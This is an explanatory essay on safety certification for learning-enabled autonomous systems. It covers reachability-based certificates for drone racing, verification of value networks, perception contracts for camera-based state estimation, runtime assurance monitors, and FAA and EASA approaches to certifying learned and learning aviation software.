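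Li and colleagues tested the approach on two small drones racing through a gate, a 12-dimensional problem in which the rival's acceleration was uncertain by 0.1 m/s². In simulation, the policy failed from one in nine starting states in the learned set, but from none of those in the set certified by cone programs. The certified states are also easier, since a competing learned policy succeeded from 99.5% of them. In a ten-dimensional simulated highway problem, the success rate was 99.2% in the learned set and 100% in the certified one.

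With real drones, the policy succeeded from all 50 certified starts after the team excluded a few crashes, which it attributed to weak batteries and to natural light that disrupted the motion-capture cameras. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of the theorem, because both faults break its assumptions, but an operator would still have to count those crashes.

The slides list two limitations. The method is "conservative by design", as the margin of 0.15 illustrates, and the value function and policy, learned offline, "could be subject to distributional shift". If a shift takes the vehicle into states that training rarely covered, the policy chooses worse controls and fewer neighbourhoods pass the check, but any certificates it produces remain valid. A shift could also make gusts stronger than the disturbance bound ε_d, which the slide's warning does not address. In that case, the check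 can succeed and the certificate can be false.

### Checking the value network itself

Other researchers do try to establish that a value network is right. Many start from DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021. It trains a network to return V for any state and time. Training needs no examples of correct values, because the algorithm measures how badly the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled points and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. DeepReach can handle problems too large to solve on a grid, but a low average violation does not rule out large errors between the samples.

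In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) use simulation to estimate how much of a network's supposed safe set is unsafe. They draw states at random from the set, run the learned controller from each and count the failures. The count gives an upper limit on the unsafe share, with only a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that an unlucky sample has made the limit wrong. At that confidence, a limit of 0.001% requires about 3.7 million simulations without a failure. In a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles, they accepted some failures and relaxed the limit from 0.001% to 0.026%, which enlarged the certified region by about 45%.

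These are percentages of states drawn from the set, not of trips. The unsafe 0.026% could all lie along an edge that a vehicle crosses on every trip.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) removes this gap by using a solver to search the whole region for points where the network violates the equation by more than ε₂ or the condition at the final time by more than ε₁. The network is then trained further near any point the solver finds. Once the solver proves that none is left, the network's value with time τ remaining differs from the true value by at most ε₁ + ε₂τ. If ε₁ is 0.01, ε₂ is 0.02 and five seconds remain, the error is at most 0.11, so a state with a network value of 0.12 is certainly safe in the model.

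This is a full certificate claim, but Solanki and colleagues' case study has only two dimensions, the position and velocity of a point. They also note that the general problem is undecidable, so no solver can settle every case.

In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) verified a learned safety filter on four tasks with three to six inputs. Their solver checks that every state-action pair the network rates as safe satisfies the constraint and leads to a state where the network rates some action as safe. The verified safe sets had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69. With an ordinary network, the verified set was empty on all four tasks, because repeated correction had shrunk the region the network rated as safe almost to nothing. Such a filter is useless, even though it never approves a dangerous action. The verified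 network has 2,560 adjustable parameters.

*Neural certificates* (Giacobbe, 2025) builds on the fact that certificates are easier to check than to find, and *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes an approach to machine learning in which a system delivers its results with checkable certificates. Checking can still be hard, however. For a neural value function, the check has to cover a continuum of states, and the solver-based proofs above are for small problems.

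### Cameras and the missing specification

All of these guarantees require knowing the state x, at least approximately. In the drone race, motion-capture cameras provided it. A car or aircraft operating on its own must often use a neural network to estimate its state from camera images, and it is hard to specify exactly what that network should do. A brake controller can be given a simple rule, such as braking fully at 20 m/s and 33.3 m from the wall. The matching rule for a camera network would be to return 34 m for every image of a car 34 m ahead, but nobody has a mathematical description of all such images.

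Modeling the camera does not solve the problem. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that physics-based models are tractable but miss effects such as stray reflections. Learned image generators capture more of these effects, but the proof then depends on whether the generator represents the world accurately.

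The paper behind Tomlin's talk has a partial answer. Li, Lee and colleagues point out that a certificate for a whole neighbourhood works without perfect state estimation. With a radius of 0.1, the estimate only has to be within 0.1 of the true state, though someone still has to show that it is.

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has proposed perception contracts for this purpose. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares them to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph: a driver who keeps the reading 5 mph below the limit cannot be speeding. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract as a map M from each true state x to a set M(x) of readings. It must meet two conditions:

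- Conformance: in every environment covered by the contract, the network's actual reading at x lies in M(x).
- Correctness: whichever reading in M(x) the controller receives, its response keeps the system inside a chosen safe set.

Correctness involves only the controller and the equations of motion, so ordinary methods can prove it. Conformance involves the camera, the weather and the network, and researchers test it on data. Suppose the braking car's contract allows errors of 2 m in distance and 1 m/s in speed, so the car starts braking when the measured distance is 38.8 m. If fog makes the network overestimate the gap by 8 m, the car starts braking at about 30.8 m and can hit the wall at 5.6 m/s. The proof of correctness still holds, but conformance fails because the error exceeds the 2 m the contract allows.

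A contract also helps engineers find where a system is unsafe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, using six- and twelve-dimensional models. Its algorithm works out the states and environments in which the guarantee holds. It can also find conditions that may break the guarantee, such as a low sun, which engineers can then test.

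During operation the vehicle does not know its true state, so it cannot look up M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract. They infer all the states that could have produced a given reading, and the controller acts on the riskiest. They tested this on 45 simulated adaptive cruise control scenarios, in conditions including rain and fog, in which the original system had violated safety. The correction kept 33 of them safe and made journeys take 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the contract did not fully conform. They trained another neural network to compute the inverse, so part of the original problem remains. The method also relies on experts to name the environmental factors that matter.

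Conformance depends on data, so it makes sense to attach a probability to it. Mitra told Quanta Magazine that his team can give "a statistical guarantee" that a network will meet its bounds. Geng and colleagues get such a guarantee from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. With 99 recorded errors, the 95th smallest bounds the next error with 95% probability, provided the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones.

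This requires more data over a whole journey. To be 95% sure of 50 steps by bounding each step separately, an engineer needs 99.9% confidence at every step, which requires at least 999 recorded errors for each. The bounds also become very wide. Geng and colleagues narrow them by treating different regions of the state space separately, since a camera may blur at high speed but not at low speed. They then use the bounds in a reachability analysis to make a claim about the closed-loop system that holds with a stated probability. On a simple simulated car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, they obtained much smaller reachable sets than a method whose bounds vary only with time. Their method is also exposed to distribution shift, because errors recorded in clear weather give no assurance about errors in fog.

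A monitor can instead recalibrate while it runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) starts from a learned value function that takes camera images as input. At each step, the filter compares the value predicted for an action with an updated value based on the next image. When the predictions have been too optimistic, the filter switches to the safe policy sooner. In simulation, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike those in training.

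Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee. It limits the long-run share of wrong predictions, but the limit takes time to become useful. With a target of 5% and a typical adjustment speed, the share could be as high as 25% after 100 steps and 7% after 1,000. They do not certify that the backup policy is safe. The updated value comes from the same network as the prediction, so if fog hides an obstacle in both images, the two values can match and the filter detects no error.

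## Certification and regulation of systems that learn

A safety proof covers one machine under stated assumptions. Before that machine can carry passengers, an aviation authority has to accept the assumptions, the software and the evidence for both. Engineers present these in an assurance argument, a structured case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Tomlin's 2017 slides include a diagram of such an argument for a machine that keeps learning after it enters service.

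### Three sources of evidence

In the diagram, three kinds of evidence feed an "Evidence-based Assurance Argumentation". Verification and testing at design time give verified or tested properties, safety monitors give enforced properties, and learning during operation gives expected properties. Each label ends with a dash and the word "Uncertainties". The dash is probably a minus sign, meaning an engineer may count only what remains of a property after allowing for the unknowns.

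For the braking car, the design-time evidence is the proof that 33.3 m is enough distance to stop, but it is uncertain whether the bound on lost braking is right. The monitor makes the car brake at 33.3 m whatever the learned controller proposes, though sensor errors and delays can affect this. Learning may be expected to give a smoother ride or a shorter gap if future roads resemble past ones.

The monitor matters most when the learned part keeps changing. If the controller retrains overnight, 10,000 test drives from the day before were done with a different controller. The proof behind the monitor assumes nothing about the controller, so it still holds after retraining. But it covers only the property that the monitor enforces, so someone would have to test again whether the car still reaches its destination.

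The slide credits no source for the diagram, so it is unclear who drew it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was launching a programme on the same subject in August 2017. Its briefing for applicants, *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), uses a different figure but has a similar split between design time and operation time, along with monitors and an assurance case. The phrase "assurance argumentation" also appears in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, slides by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues from a DARPA-funded project. Several groups were evidently using these ideas, so the slide alone is not enough to credit Tomlin with them.

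DARPA started the programme because existing methods were, in Neema's words, "predicated on the assumption that the systems, once deployed, do not learn" (quoted in DARPA, 2017). In his briefing, Neema marks much of the evidence about learned components as "conditional" and has monitors check the assumptions behind it during operation. He also cites a RAND estimate that testing alone could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. One illustrative target was to cut the number of physical trials, which was then 10,000 to 100,000, by a factor of 1,000.

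### Drones on highways

In *UAV Traffic Management (UTM)* (February 2018), Tomlin listed three aims for drone traffic: safety, simplicity and the ability to adapt to new information. She linked simplicity to computation and adaptability to data.

Her first example was a collision-avoidance test in which pilots were "instructed to attempt to collide vehicles". This is a harder test than ordinary traffic, where dangerous encounters are rare, and the pilots take the role of the disturbance in the mathematics. They may still miss the worst manoeuvre, and the slide doesn't include the number of attempts or near misses.

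In the remaining traffic examples, drones fly in platoons on air highways. One vehicle merges onto a highway, a second joins its platoon, and later four more line up behind the leader. Tomlin's 2017 slides already included highways among the remedies for high dimensions.

Three numbers describe an encounter between two drones that fly at a fixed speed and height: how far ahead the other drone is, how far to the side, and the difference in heading. With 100 grid points for each number, the table of the value function has a million entries. Five drones that can all meet at once need twelve numbers, and the table grows to 10²⁴ entries. An engineer could check the drones in pairs, but a turn that avoids one drone may lead into another. In a single lane, though, no two drones collide as long as each keeps clear of the one ahead.

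A highway also limits what the other vehicle can do. Two drones flying at 10 m/s can approach head-on at 20 m/s, so a drone that needs 3 s to get out of the way must react when the other is 60 m away. If everyone on the highway flies in the same direction at between 9 and 11 m/s, the gap closes at 2 m/s at most, and 6 m is enough. But routes are longer, and a 5 km trip in a straight line becomes 7 km along two highways, 3 km and 4 km long, that meet at a right angle.

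All this assumes that the other vehicles obey the rules. Tomlin's slides include an intruder that does not, first in simulation and then in an experiment with a human at the controls. The platoon has to respond, and the simulated vehicles must stay outside the reachable sets drawn around them. The proof for orderly traffic does not cover intruders, so they require a second proof, with its own limit on how many can arrive at once.

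Neither slide deck contains a position on any law or agency rule, or on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). DARPA (2022) lists two conference sessions on AI and autonomous vehicles at which Tomlin was due to speak, but gives only their titles.

### Why existing rules fit badly

Aviation's software rules rely on traceability. Engineers break a requirement for the aircraft into requirements for its systems, then for each item of software, and then into code. An inspector can follow the links in either direction. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) explains that learning breaks these links. A designer cannot derive thousands of network weights from a requirement, or show that together they satisfy it.

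Testing standards also run into trouble with neural networks. For critical software, engineers have to show that their tests exercised every part of the code. A rule such as "brake if the gap is below 33.3 m" needs at least two tests, one on each side of the threshold. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. An inspector can therefore learn almost nothing from the coverage figure about how thorough the testing was.

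In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, written for NASA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) describe what could replace the missing evidence. They ask for proof that the data represent the conditions of use, that the network generalises to unseen inputs, and that small disturbances to an input do not disrupt the network's behaviour. Nobody can measure performance on every future input, so engineers test the network on separate data and limit how much worse it may do there than on its training data.

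Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that such performance measures are hard to relate to safety objectives. Suppose a camera network misjudges distance by 0.4 m in 99% of images and by 8 m in the other 1%, which show fog. Its average error is under 0.5 m, yet the foggy images could cause a crash. A reachability analysis needs the largest error, or at least a bound on the error that holds with a stated probability.

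The recommendations focus on static networks trained offline on labelled examples. Tomlin's 2017 quadrotor falls outside that scope because it learned in flight and by trial and error.

### What NASA asks of a monitor

NASA has separate guidance on runtime assurance, the use of monitors that intervene. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) divides it into four functions. One ensures the inputs can be trusted, a monitor watches for violations, a switch disconnects the complex function, and a backup takes over. The backup may offer reduced service as long as it is safe. Military aircraft already use such a system to avoid flying into the ground. It warns the pilot and takes control if the pilot does not respond.

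Tomlin's approach fits some of Brat and Pai's recommendations well. They want the backup to be safe from any viable state in which the monitor might switch to it, and a value function is designed to prove this. They also want safety properties stated precisely, and the function l(x) does that for collisions.

Tomlin's quadrotor would have had more trouble meeting other requirements in the guidance. The monitor should not fail under the conditions that make the main function fail, but the quadrotor's learned controller and its monitor both depended on motion-capture cameras for the vehicle's state. The guidance also requires stable responses, and the quadrotor switched rapidly between controllers. These are shortcomings of a laboratory experiment, and an engineer could fix them with a second sensor and a smoother filter.

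A deeper disagreement is over how much assurance a function still needs once it has a monitor. ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard, supports runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the usual development checks. Brat and Pai hold that the monitored function must still be assured, because it can interact with the monitor in hazardous ways and a sound function adds another layer of defence. The modular approach that Fisac and colleagues described in 2017 is closer to the ASTM view, since their proof works even for a controller with no skill. The proof is mathematically correct, but a bad controller triggers the monitor far more often, and each intervention is another chance for a wrong bound or a faulty sensor to cause a failure. If a monitor fails once in 10,000 interventions, a controller that needs it every minute is much riskier than one that needs it once a year.

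The FAA has three questions about runtime assurance. One is why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safety. In the braking car example, the backup can't be the primary system because a car that always brakes fully is safe but can't take anyone to work. The other two questions are harder to answer. They are whether the model used to judge safety is right, and how confident anyone can be that the backup will perform. Tomlin's online validation tries to check the model in flight, but the version her group flew tested the disturbance only at the current state.

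### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's roadmap separates "learned AI", which is fixed before use, from "learning AI", which changes in operation. A company can collect data in service and retrain a learned system, but each new version must go through safety assurance. With a learning system, nobody can approve every version, so the assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA gave this work a lower priority and expected it to remain at the research stage for more than three years, beyond mid-2027. For the most critical learned systems, it thought common methods might be possible in three to five years.

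Tomlin's work includes both learned and learning systems. The drone-racing policy that Li and colleagues trained offline is a learned system, even though a certification step checks its plans in flight. The 2017 quadrotor is a learning system, and so is its monitor in the flights where new data changed the disturbance bound and the safe set. A monitor with a fixed bound can supply stable evidence about a controller that keeps changing. A monitor that also learns complicates the case for relying on monitors, because a regulator then has to assure the same component that was meant to make the controller's learning acceptable. A sensible compromise would let new data shrink the safe set at once but require approval before enlarging it. The car could then move its braking point out from 33.3 m to 40 m on its own, but would need approval to move it in to 28.6 m.

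### The FAA and EASA in 2026

The FAA works from individual projects towards general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a project in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruise altitudes to pilots. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety, and this function was level D. Collins and the FAA agreed in a project-specific document on what evidence would be acceptable, and the network still had to meet all the usual requirements. The case shows that a learned component can fit within existing regulations, but this network did not learn during use and a pilot made every decision.

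The roadmap scheduled position papers on specific uses for early 2026 and set no date for the more general guidance that would follow. The FAA states on its *Technical Discipline* page for the field that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. These general standards cover systems that assist people or work with them. They include supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning for later (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

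In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. This brings the guidance closer to the systems Tomlin studies, but the draft is for consultation and does not offer a route to approval. EASA (2026) adds, in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and suggests asking applicants how they will detect degraded performance and changes in the data after deployment.

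A joint standard, now in draft as ED-324, could bring the two agencies together. Its target date is 31 December 2026, and a study of what it would need for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027, according to *WG-114*, a page from the European standards group EUROCAE. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing before the latest delay, report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, and that the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and gives too little attention to the finished product. Tomlin's certificates would help with the finished product because they don't depend on how the training went. But a collision-avoidance system that takes control of an aircraft would probably need a higher level than C, so the first edition would not be enough.

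### Robots whose harms are hard to specify

Tomlin attended a US National Science Foundation workshop on safe AI in February 2025, and a 2026 paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute thanks her for feedback. Neither is evidence that she endorses the conclusions. Her methods raise the question of whether a monitor built to prevent collisions can also prevent other kinds of harm from general-purpose robots, including those that run on foundation models (large networks trained on broad data).

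For some harms, an engineer can write a safety margin based on the distance between a robot arm and a person's head, the force of a grip, or how far a robot can lean before it falls. Each margin is a function of the physical state, so the same theory applies, although the state of a robot with many joints has far too many dimensions for a grid.

Other harms depend on facts that are missing from such a state. A kitchen robot that hands someone a glass makes the same movement whether the glass holds water or bleach. To stop the robot from handing someone bleach to drink, the monitor needs information about what is in the glass and who is about to drink it. A neural network would probably have to supply that information, and its mistakes would then carry over to the monitor. Designers can easily add "contains bleach" to the state, but nobody can list every such fact in advance for a robot meant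 to do any household task, whereas an aircraft's designers can list most of the ways it might hit something.

Choosing a backup is also difficult, because stopping is not always safe. The braking car can stop, and a quadrotor in a laboratory can hover, but a robot that freezes while helping a patient out of bed may drop the patient, and one that stops halfway through moving a burning pan does not get the fire away. Brat and Pai require a backup that is safe from every state where it might take over, which would mean a separate safe response for each of these tasks. A manufacturer could meet this requirement sooner by approving a robot for a short list of tasks, much as the FAA began with a network that only recommends altitudes.
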